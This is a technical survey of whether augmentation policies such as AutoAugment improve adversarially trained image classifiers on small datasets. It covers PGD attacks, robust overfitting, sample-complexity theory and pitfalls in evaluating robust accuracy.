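# Data augmentation for adversarial training on small datasets

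## Adversarial training and augmentation policies

Adversarial training trains an image classifier so that small malicious changes to a picture do not change the classifier's answer. Data augmentation is the much older practice of training on altered copies of the available images (mirrored, shifted, rotated or recoloured) to get more use from a limited collection. Adversarial training needs more images than ordinary training, and people who want a robust classifier often cannot collect more, so they combine it with augmentation. AutoAugment (2018) is the best known of several strong, ready-made augmentation recipes. The question is whether such a recipe can make up for the lack of images.

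Researchers have disagreed about whether augmentation beyond simple flips and crops makes adversarially trained models more robust, and much of the dispute depends on details of procedure. Before Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) wrote *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, three groups had tried such augmentation and reported no gain, even though additional images improved robustness. Rebuffi and colleagues obtained a gain after changing the training procedure. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) obtained one with AutoAugment in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*.

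### Adversarial examples and the limit of 8/255

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost the same as a normal one and yet receives the wrong label. An attacker who knows the classifier can make one by nudging every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give an idea of the damage. Their ordinarily trained network recognised 99.2% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set, and 6.4% after a single nudge of this kind. (The nudge was a generous one: 0.3 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.)

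A claim of robustness therefore needs a stated limit on what the attacker may do. For small colour images the usual limit is 8/255. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each between 0 and 255. The attacker may change all of these values at once, each by up to 8 in either direction, which is about 3% of the range. This is a bound on the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the perturbation, which is the size of the largest change to any single value.

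Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when a specified attack perturbs the images within a specified limit.

### The objective and one PGD step

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss on the training images as small as possible, the loss being a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the true label. Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the first:

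$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $f_\theta$ the classifier with weights $\theta$, $L$ the loss, $\delta$ the perturbation and $\epsilon$ the limit on its size. The inner maximization finds the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most, as an attacker would, and the outer minimization finds weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. Mądry and colleagues liked this formulation because a small inner maximum amounts to a guarantee that no permitted perturbation fools the model on that image.

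Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so in practice an attack approximates it. The standard choice is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random perturbation within the limit and repeats one update:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

For example, a red value of 120 might have a current perturbation of +7, with a step size $\alpha$ of 2/255. The program runs the perturbed image through the network and computes the loss. It then backpropagates as in ordinary training, but computes the gradient with respect to the pixels and leaves the weights unchanged. If the gradient for this red value is positive, a brighter red would raise the loss. The update uses only the gradient's sign, so the perturbation rises by 2, to +9. That exceeds the limit, so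 the projection cuts it back to +8 and the attacked value becomes 128. Every other value in the image goes through the same update at the same time.

Ten such steps make PGD-10. Tack and colleagues used it with these settings to both train and test their models in their study of augmentation. Ten steps of 2 total 20, enough to cross the whole permitted range from −8 to +8. After the attack, the training program updates the weights on the attacked images as it would on ordinary ones.

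Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD comes close to the true maximum by restarting it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, though isolated points with higher loss could still exist.

On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs, their wide network reached 95.2% accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training with seven steps of size 2 and a perturbation limit of 8, clean accuracy was 87.3%. Robust accuracy was 50.0% against a seven-step PGD attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step one. Because robust accuracy depends on the attack, later work usually also tests against AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of several attacks.

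### Where augmentation enters

Augmentation changes the image before the attack begins. If $T$ is a randomly chosen transformation, the loss for one image becomes, in the form that Tack and colleagues give,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(T(x)+\delta),\,y\big).$$

The program loads an image, transforms it, runs PGD on the transformed version, and trains the model on the result. In the next pass through the data, it draws a new transformation and computes a new perturbation.

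The limit of 8/255 applies only to $\delta$, so a rotation or colour change in $T$ may alter a pixel by a hundred levels, as long as the label remains correct. Because the attack comes after augmentation, PGD fits the perturbation to the exact image that the network receives. If the order were reversed, a rotation or crop could blur or remove part of the perturbation, and the network would train against a weaker attack than intended.

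The usual default augmentation in adversarial training is a random horizontal flip, followed by padding the image by 4 pixels on each side and taking a random crop of the original size. In this report, "base augmentation" means this default. Studies that add an augmentation policy nearly always add it to base augmentation.

Strong augmentation alone does not produce a robust model, so it can at most supplement adversarial training. In *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) compared networks trained with and without MixUp, an augmentation that blends pairs of images. They trained both on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, without adversarial training. Against a one-step attack that had full access to the model and could change each pixel value by at most 4, the error was 75.2% with MixUp and 90.7% without it. Against a ten-step attack, the error was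 99.6% with MixUp and 99.9% without it.

### TRADES and AWP

Many of the relevant experiments use a variant of the basic objective. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed TRADES, which adds the loss on the clean image to a penalty for predictions that change under attack:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

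The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The weight $\beta$ controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the model's weights as well as the images. For each batch, AWP finds the adversarial images, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most raises the loss of the whole batch. The shift is limited to a fixed fraction of the norm of each layer's weights. AWP computes the weight update with the shifted weights, then removes the shift. This is meant to keep the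 loss low when the weights change slightly, a property associated with a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. According to *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022), AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training, but too large a weight perturbation lowers robustness.

### How the policies are built

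An augmentation policy specifies which transformations to apply, how often and how strongly. People designed these policies by hand until 2018, when *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) replaced manual design with an automated search.

Their search space contains 16 operations, including shearing, shifting, rotating, inverting the colours, and changing contrast, brightness or sharpness. A sub-policy applies two operations in sequence, each with its own probability and strength. For example, one sub-policy for CIFAR-10 rotates the image with probability 0.7 at strength 2, then shifts it sideways with probability 0.3 at strength 9. It leaves about one image in five (0.3 × 0.7) unchanged.

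The search uses reinforcement learning. A small recurrent network, the controller, proposes a policy of five sub-policies. The program trains a small classifier with that policy and measures its accuracy on held-out images. It uses this accuracy as the reward to update the controller, making policies similar to the successful ones more likely. With 10 strengths and 11 probabilities for each operation, there are about 2.9 × 10³² possible policies, of which the controller sampled some 15,000 per dataset. Cubuk and colleagues then combined the five best policies into one with 25 sub-policies. Training with this final policy applies one randomly chosen sub-policy to each image in each batch.

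On CIFAR-10, AutoAugment applied base augmentation first, then the searched policy, then Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image. Tack and colleagues follow the same convention and count flips, crops and Cutout as part of AutoAugment. Comparing AutoAugment with base augmentation therefore usually measures the combined effect of the searched operations and Cutout. Separating the two requires a third run that adds only Cutout to base augmentation.

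This search rewarded clean accuracy after ordinary training, not robust accuracy. Repeating it with a better-suited reward would not be easy. The CIFAR-10 search took about 5,000 GPU hours, and Zhang and colleagues report in the TRADES paper that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. Borrowing a ready-made policy is attractive because it avoids this computation.

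It is unclear how much AutoAugment's search contributed. With a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the test error was 3.9% with base augmentation, 3.1% with Cutout added and 2.6% with AutoAugment. When Cubuk and colleagues replaced the learned policy with random ones from the same search space, the error averaged 3.1%, the same as with Cutout.

Later methods dropped the search. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) picks N operations at random from a list of 14 and applies them all at the same strength, M. The user chooses N and M by trying a few values on the task itself. On the same network and dataset, RandAugment reached 97.3% accuracy, compared with 97.4% for AutoAugment.

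*TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) removes tuning entirely. It applies one random operation to each image, at a strength chosen at random from the full range. With a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, TrivialAugment reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for RandAugment and 82.9% for AutoAugment. At least in ordinary training, variety seems to matter more than a carefully learned policy.

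The remaining methods are simpler operations that people use alone or on top of a policy. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) introduces Cutout, which places a blank square at a random position in the image. The square is 16 × 16 pixels for the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10 and 8 × 8 for CIFAR-100. It may extend past the edge of the image, which DeVries and Taylor found critical to good performance, probably because some images then stay largely visible.

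MixUp averages two training images pixel by pixel with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. It averages their labels with the same weights. CutMix (Yun, Han et al., 2019) instead pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights the labels by area. If a patch of cat covers 40% of a picture of a dog, the label becomes 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat. The result looks more natural locally than a MixUp blend. On CIFAR-100, with a large PyramidNet, the error was 16.5% for both the baseline and Cutout, 15.6% for MixUp and 14.5% for CutMix. Both mixing methods change the label $y$ as well as the image $x$, so in adversarial training the network has to predict a blended label for a perturbed image.

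AugMix sends an image through several chains of operations and mixes the outputs. It also adds a loss term that penalizes inconsistent predictions across several augmented versions of the image. Müller and Hutter distinguish it from the other methods because it was designed more for robustness than for test accuracy. Here robustness means resistance to accidental damage such as noise and blur, rather than to adversarial attacks.

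### What AutoAugment did for small datasets in ordinary training

The hope that AutoAugment would help adversarial training rests largely on its results with few training images. Cubuk and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 to 4,000 training images and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, to 1,000. They also applied the policy they had found on ImageNet, unchanged, to five small datasets whose classes are often hard to tell apart. The table gives test error in per cent. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN rows are for a Wide-ResNet-28-10, and the others are for an Inception v4 trained from scratch.

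| Training set | Images | Classes | Baseline | With Cutout | With AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full | 50,000 | 10 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, reduced | 4,000 | 10 | 18.8 | 16.5 | 14.1 |
| SVHN, reduced | 1,000 | 10 | 13.2 | 32.5 | 8.2 |
| Oxford 102 Flowers | 2,040 | 102 | 6.7 | – | 4.6 |
| Caltech-101 | 3,060 | 102 | 19.4 | – | 13.1 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 3,680 | 37 | 13.5 | – | 11.0 |
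| FGVC Aircraft | 6,667 | 100 | 9.1 | – | 7.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 8,144 | 196 | 6.4 | – | 5.2 |

The AutoAugment figures for CIFAR-10 include Cutout, so the fair comparison is with the Cutout column. Compared with Cutout alone, the policy lowered error by 2.4 percentage points on the reduced set and 0.5 on the full one. Cubuk and colleagues concluded that the improvement is larger on the reduced dataset, and expected the effect of augmentation to shrink as training sets grow. The gain is larger in percentage points, but as a share of the error with Cutout alone, the two gains are nearly equal, at about 15% and 16%. These results therefore don't show that the policy works better when data are scarce.

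The results on the reduced sets are also less persuasive than the five transfer results. The search had used the same 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 SVHN images, so each policy suited its data by construction. The transfer results do not have this weakness. A policy borrowed from another dataset cut the error by almost a third on the flowers and Caltech-101, with only 20 and 30 training images per class respectively, and by about a fifth on the other three sets.

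In the SVHN row, Cutout with a 20 × 20 square, a size that DeVries and Taylor had tuned on the full dataset, more than doubled the error on 1,000 images. Cubuk and colleagues omitted Cutout from their AutoAugment run on that subset. Cutout can still help on small datasets. It reduced the error on the reduced CIFAR-10, and DeVries and Taylor found that it lowered the error from 14.2% to 12.7% on STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training images, after they had tuned the size on that dataset. The higher error on SVHN is therefore probably due to using a strength tuned on a larger dataset.

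The RandAugment experiments support the same conclusion. Cubuk and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on subsets of CIFAR-10 at a range of augmentation strengths. Smaller subsets could gain more from augmentation, 3.0% compared with 1.5% in their example, but the best strength fell steadily as the training set shrank. They had expected the reverse, since a small dataset seems to call for stronger regularisation. They tentatively suggest that aggressive distortion leaves too little signal when there are few training images.

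So there were good reasons to try AutoAugment in adversarial training, where images are usually scarce. However, all of this evidence concerns clean accuracy.

### The datasets, and what "small" means

Most experiments on augmentation in adversarial training use one of five public datasets. The counts below are for training images only.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images | Images per class |
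|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, finer categories | 100 | 50,000 | 500 |
| SVHN | Digits from house numbers | 10 | 73,257 | about 7,300 on average |
| Tiny ImageNet | Reduced ImageNet photographs | 200 | 100,000 | 500 |
| Imagenette | Ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes | 10 | 9,469 | about 950 |

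SVHN also comes with 531,131 easier extra images, which some studies add to the training set and others leave out. The Imagenette figures are from the current release.

"Small", or the low-data regime, here means training with few images for the difficulty of the task, such as 500 or fewer per class. The total number of images is a poor guide, since Tiny ImageNet has twice as many as CIFAR-10 but a tenth as many per class. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have 500 images per class at full size. CIFAR-10, SVHN and Imagenette have 500 or fewer only when an experimenter discards part of the training set.

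The definition of a small dataset should include the difficulty of the task, because the same number of examples can be plenty for one problem and too few for another. In the AutoAugment experiments, a Wide-ResNet-28-10 with baseline augmentation had an error rate of 13.2% on SVHN after training on 100 images per class. On CIFAR-10, its error rate was 18.8% even with 400 images per class.

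## Why adversarial training needs more data

Adversarially trained networks can have much higher robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked images) on the training set than on the test set. This difference is called the robust generalisation gap. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 that classified almost all attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images, a gap of about 50 percentage points. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%.

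The gap between a model's accuracy on attacked training images and on attacked test images is the first thing to compute when estimating how much a shortage of images lowers accuracy under attack. A model that also fails on attacked training images has a different problem, such as a network that is too small, and more images may not fix it.

### The Gaussian model

To find out how many examples robustness requires in principle, Schmidt and colleagues analysed an artificial problem with two classes. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, generated from its label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability:

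$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d)$$

The positive class is centred at $\theta^*$ and the negative class at $-\theta^*$. The vector $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate has size 1. The noise $\sigma$ may be as large as $c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$. The learner has to estimate $\theta^*$ from $n$ labelled examples.

One example is enough for clean accuracy. The learner sets $w = yx$ and classifies a new example $x'$ by the sign of the inner product $\langle w, x'\rangle$. The signal contributes about $d$ to the size of this product. The noise contributes about $\sigma^2\sqrt d$, or $c^2 d$, which is smaller when $c$ is small. Each coordinate of $w$ is a poor estimate, but the errors mostly cancel across the many coordinates. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the classification error is at most 1% with high probability.

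An attacker prevents this cancellation. By moving every coordinate of $x'$ by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, the attacker lowers the score by $\epsilon\sum_j |w_j|$, so every error in $w$ now counts against the classifier. Suppose $w$ is an average over $n$ examples. The noise in each coordinate is then about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, and as long as noise dominates, the attack costs about $\epsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$. The signal $d$ survives only if

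$$n \gtrsim \epsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \epsilon^2\sqrt d .$$

This rough calculation agrees with their theorem, which covers $\epsilon$ up to 1/4. When $\epsilon$ is below about $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$, the attack is so weak that one example is still enough.

Schmidt and colleagues also prove that with fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, no algorithm does appreciably better under attack than guessing. With so few examples, the best available estimate of the class centre is small in every coordinate. The attacker can therefore subtract this estimate from positive examples and add it to negative ones without exceeding the perturbation limit, after which the learner cannot tell the two classes apart.

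A 32 × 32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the robust classifier therefore needs on the order of a constant times 55 examples, while the ordinary classifier needs one. Doubling the image's side to 64 pixels doubles the robust classifier's requirement, and doubling $\epsilon$ quadruples it.

The theorem does not imply that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier needs 55 times as many photographs as an ordinary one. It leaves its constants unspecified, and $\epsilon$ is relative to the size of the class centre, so a limit of 8/255 has no direct equivalent. The model also gives every coordinate independent noise, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated. Finally, a single example is enough to train an ordinary classifier in the model, but not to learn to recognise cats in photographs.

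How much more data robustness requires also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, Schmidt and colleagues let every coordinate be exactly $+1$ or $-1$. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each attacked coordinate back to $\pm1$ removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and then one example is enough again. A rounding layer reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST, where the digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

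Their experiments on real images support the general claim. They trained networks on class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, each subset containing the smaller ones, and picked the best result for each size. On SVHN, where more than 600,000 images were available, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

### Robust overfitting

Part of the robust generalisation gap opens late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy throughout the run. They cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy against PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then declined to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. In ordinary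 training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off.

The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. The table gives their results for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, converted from error to robust accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Best checkpoint | End of training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
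| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

The CIFAR-100 model lost about a quarter of its best robust accuracy, compared with a seventh for the CIFAR-10 model, which had ten times as many images per class. This fits the idea that having less data makes robust overfitting worse. ImageNet fits less well, since it is the largest of the four datasets and had the largest fall.

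Smoother learning-rate schedules only made the decline in robustness more gradual, and they lowered peak robustness. Wider networks had higher peak and final robustness, but the gap between the two remained.

Stopping early was the remedy that worked. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the checkpoint that scored highest on them. With a ResNet-18, this checkpoint reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, close to the 53.3% of the run's best checkpoint. Setting aside 1,000 images uses only 2% of a training set of 50,000, but it would use 20% of a set of 5,000.

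Early stopping also explained much of the apparent progress in the field. With the same wide network and 20-step attack, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint, compared with the published 56.6% for TRADES. Augmentation policies therefore have to be compared with an early-stopped baseline.

Rice and colleagues made that comparison for Cutout and MixUp, after tuning the strength of each. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 51.2% with Cutout and 50.9% with MixUp, so neither matched early stopping. Their best checkpoints reached 53.3% and 53.7%, about the same as the baseline's 53.3%. Weak settings did not stop the overfitting, and strong ones kept the network from learning enough. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels guessed by an ordinary classifier, raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy to 59.8%. New images helped more than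 altered copies, but Rice and colleagues tested no policy like AutoAugment and used only the full CIFAR-10 training set.

### Explanations of robust overfitting

Researchers still disagree about the cause, and the answer affects what augmentation could do about it.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, attribute the decline to the loss of features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help to distinguish both cars and trucks from animals. But wheels in a picture of a car raise the score for "truck", which training penalises when the label is 100% car. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further only by relying less on such features. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, their measure of shared features rose until the best checkpoint at epoch 108 and had dropped markedly by the end. When they trained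 with softer labels from a teacher network, both the measure and robust accuracy changed little. The evidence is mostly correlational, but it suggests that softening the labels may matter as much as altering the images.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, point to particular training images instead. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 models, using six methods and ten random seeds, and looked for images that all 60 misclassified at their best checkpoints. They call these images robustly unlearnable for that architecture. There were 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for a ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a Wide-ResNet-34-10. For a simplified two-layer network, they prove that training towards confident answers on such images leads the network to memorise noise, because it cannot use the real feature, and that this noise eventually overwhelms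 what it had learned correctly.

If unlearnable images cause robust overfitting, more images of the same kind would not remove the cause, and a strong augmentation policy might make some learnable images unlearnable for a small network. But the number of unlearnable images cannot be the whole explanation, because it is much smaller for wide networks, and Rice and colleagues found substantial robust overfitting at every width.

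*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that the training objective is at fault. The attack and the training both use a loss that is only a stand-in for classification errors. The paper proposes an attack that directly targets the margin by which the correct class outscores the others, and robust overfitting disappeared in its experiments. If the objective is at fault, some of the lost accuracy is not due to a lack of data.

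Other explanations are more abstract. *PRBench* (2025) singles out an analysis in which taking the maximum over perturbations makes the loss less smooth, which adds a term to the generalisation error. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that a sufficiently smooth function which fits noisy training labels too closely must have a robust generalisation gap. Its lower bound on the function's steepness grows as $n^{1/d}$. For $n = 50{,}000$ images with $d = 3{,}072$ values each, that factor is about 1.004, so the bound gives no practical guide to how much data to collect.

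### What happens when CIFAR-10 shrinks

Discarding images at random gives a more direct estimate. Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning*, did this to save computing time. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a fast, single-step attack, dropped a random share of the images early in training, and tested the result with AutoAttack. Each row below averages 30 models, with accuracy in per cent.

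| Images kept | Images per class, about | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 79.7 | 44.6 |
| 80% | 4,000 | 73.3 | 39.6 |
| 40% | 2,000 | 64.0 | 33.5 |

Kaufmann and colleagues also report that keeping 60% of the images lowered robust accuracy by 7 or 8 points, and that keeping 20% lowered it by 14 points. That would put robust accuracy at around 31% with about 1,000 images per class.

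Whether a data shortage reduces robust accuracy more than clean accuracy depends on how the loss is measured. When 40% of the images remained, clean accuracy fell by more percentage points (15.6, compared with 11.1 for robust accuracy), but robust accuracy lost a larger share of its starting value (about 25%, compared with 20%).

Removing the first 10,000 images led to a 5-point drop, but removing the next 20,000 led to a further drop of only 6 points, which is odd because images normally matter more as they become scarcer. One likely reason is that the network also trained less on the smaller sets. With 40% of the images, a run took 16 minutes instead of 30 and made far fewer weight updates, so some of the drop may be due to less training rather than less data. However, the network saw the full dataset before the images were removed, which would make the effect of removing them look smaller.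 Even the smallest set had twice as many images per class as the 500 that mark the low-data regime, so the results do not show how steep the drop becomes there.

Someone with their own dataset can get a better estimate by training on nested, class-balanced subsets, as Schmidt and colleagues did, and giving every run the same number of weight updates. If robust accuracy still rises between half the data and all of it, more images would probably help.

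The choice of which images to remove also matters. When Kaufmann and colleagues removed 60% of the images by dropping equal numbers with the highest and lowest loss, robust accuracy was 25.3%, compared with 33.5% for random removal. The drop came mainly from losing the low-loss images, which are easy for the network to classify. Removing only high-loss images did slightly worse than random removal. *Less is More* (2023) reports that training on a better-chosen subset can match or exceed the robust accuracy of training on the full dataset. This can save time with a large dataset, but people with a small one rarely have images to spare.

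### Theories in which more data hurts

Two theoretical papers from 2020 reach conclusions that seem to contradict all this. Both use a Gaussian model much like that of Schmidt and colleagues, but measure the loss on clean test data. (Both also cite Schmidt and colleagues as requiring a number of samples proportional to $d$, whereas the theorem has $\sqrt d$.)

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, compare the clean loss of a robust classifier with that of an ordinary one trained on the same examples. Let $\mu$ be the size of the class centre in each coordinate. If $\epsilon$ is larger than $\mu$, the difference between the two losses grows with every added example. If $\epsilon$ is smaller, the difference grows at first and then shrinks. The growing stage lasts for a number of examples of order

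$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2 \log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon/\mu},$$

which becomes arbitrarily long as $\epsilon$ approaches $\mu$. With $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.9$, their theorem guarantees that the difference keeps growing up to 18 examples.

In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) examine only the robust classifier's clean loss. They find that more data always lowers this loss against a weak attacker but eventually raises it against an attacker with $\epsilon \ge \mu$. For attackers of intermediate strength, the loss falls, rises for a while and then falls again as data is added.

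The proof for the intermediate case has a flaw. In one dimension, the robust classifier's weight $w$ should maximise $wu - \epsilon|w|$ between $-W$ and $W$, where $u$ is the average of $yx$ over the training set. If $u = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the best choice is $w = 0$, which scores 0, but the formula in the proof gives $w = -W$, which scores $-1.5W$. With the correct choice, more data still hurts against a strong attacker, but the temporary rise disappears for this loss function. However, Min and colleagues also find a temporary rise in simulations that count classification errors without using the formula.

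The condition for harm is strict. When $\epsilon$ exceeds $\mu$ everywhere, the attacker can erase the average difference between the classes, and no classifier can be robust, however much data it has. Schmidt and colleagues assume that $\epsilon$ is at most 1/4 when a typical coordinate of the class centre is 1, so the theorems do not conflict. The CIFAR-10 results also seem to fall under the weak-attacker case. In Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy after adversarial training rose from 64.0% to 79.7% as the training set grew from 40% of its full size to 100%.

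### Can augmented copies replace new images?

The case for augmentation begins with the claim that a shortage of images limits robust accuracy. The robust generalisation gap and the subset experiments support this claim, though the network's size or the training objective may account for some of the lost accuracy. New images also seem likely to help, since unlabelled images helped Rice and colleagues.

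Augmentation must preserve the label, and in adversarial training the evidence for that label must remain after both the transformation and the attack that follows. If a policy halves an image's contrast, a person can still recognise the object, but the differences between classes are half as large. The attacker can still change each pixel value by up to 8. In the Gaussian model, this is equivalent to doubling $\epsilon$, which quadruples the number of examples needed.

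The weakest premise is that a transformed copy is worth as much as a new image. Ten rotated versions of one cat show how a cat looks when rotated, but they show nothing about other cats. The Gaussian model makes it possible to put a number on this. Averaging reduces noise because each example has its own, independent noise. If there are $m$ copies of each of $n$ images, and the noise in two copies of the same image has correlation $\rho$, the average is only as accurate as one over

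$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent examples. However many copies there are, this never exceeds $n/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.5, unlimited copies are worth at most a doubling of the dataset. With 0.9, they add about 11%.

Some transformations help more. If a class is symmetric and the noise in each pixel is independent, a mirror image is worth a new example, because the noise at each position now comes from a different pixel. The extra information comes from knowing that mirroring does not change the class. Without such knowledge there is nothing to gain, because the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues holds for every algorithm that starts from $n$ examples, including one that first makes altered copies of them. Base augmentation already exploits mirroring and small shifts, so AutoAugment's gain must come from other regularities, such as the fact that a change of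 colour or a slight rotation seldom changes what an object is.

There is little other theory about augmentation and robustness. *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?* (Rajput, Feng and colleagues, 2019) studies whether augmentation can guarantee a margin, meaning a minimum distance between the training points and the classifier's decision boundary. For linear classifiers, guaranteeing a margin requires at least $d+1$ added points, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so they need at least 3,073 added points. Adding random noise of length $r$ to the training points is an inefficient way to guarantee a margin. Training for 200 passes through CIFAR-10 would produce ten million noisy copies, and with that many the paper's bound limits the guaranteed margin to about 12% of $r$, with 99% probability.

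Larger noise gives a larger margin, but too much mixes the classes. With a well-chosen noise length, on the order of $d^2$ copies of each image, or about 9 million ignoring constant factors, are enough to guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible margin. These results help explain why augmentation alone is a poor defence. They are less informative about augmentation combined with adversarial training, which already pushes the boundary away from the training images but falls short on new ones. Rajput and colleagues leave crops, flips and rotations as an open problem, because these can move an image much further than their analysis allows.

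## Measuring robust accuracy before comparing policies

Experiments have given very different answers on whether AutoAugment's altered copies make up for missing images. Tack and colleagues reported that AutoAugment raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 10 points. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, retrained the same network with the same settings and found a gain of less than one point over an early-stopped baseline. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of attack and the choice of which saved checkpoint to test.

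### Why PGD can overstate robust accuracy

When an attack fails on an image, either no harmful perturbation exists or the search was too weak to find one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss.

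An attack with many steps can still overestimate robust accuracy, because with a fixed step size the loss stops rising after a few steps. The baseline model of Tack and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 45.0% under PGD-20 and 44.9% under PGD-100, but 40.4% under AutoAttack.

The problem with the loss is visible in its gradient. Let $z_i$ be the network's raw score for class $i$ (its logit), $p_i$ the resulting probability and $y$ the correct class. PGD follows

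$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x\,(z_i - z_y) .$$

If the network is extremely confident in the correct class, $p_y$ is almost 1, so every other $p_i$ is almost 0 and the sum is nearly zero. The computer may then round the gradient to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any predicted class. For one published model, robust accuracy was 79.7% under a 100-step attack on the cross-entropy loss but 40.2% under AutoAttack.

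The formula also suggests that the attack is weaker against unconfident networks. The attack pushes the image towards each wrong class in proportion to that class's probability. If the probability is spread over many wrong classes, the attack pushes towards all of them at once, although it needs only one to overtake the correct class.

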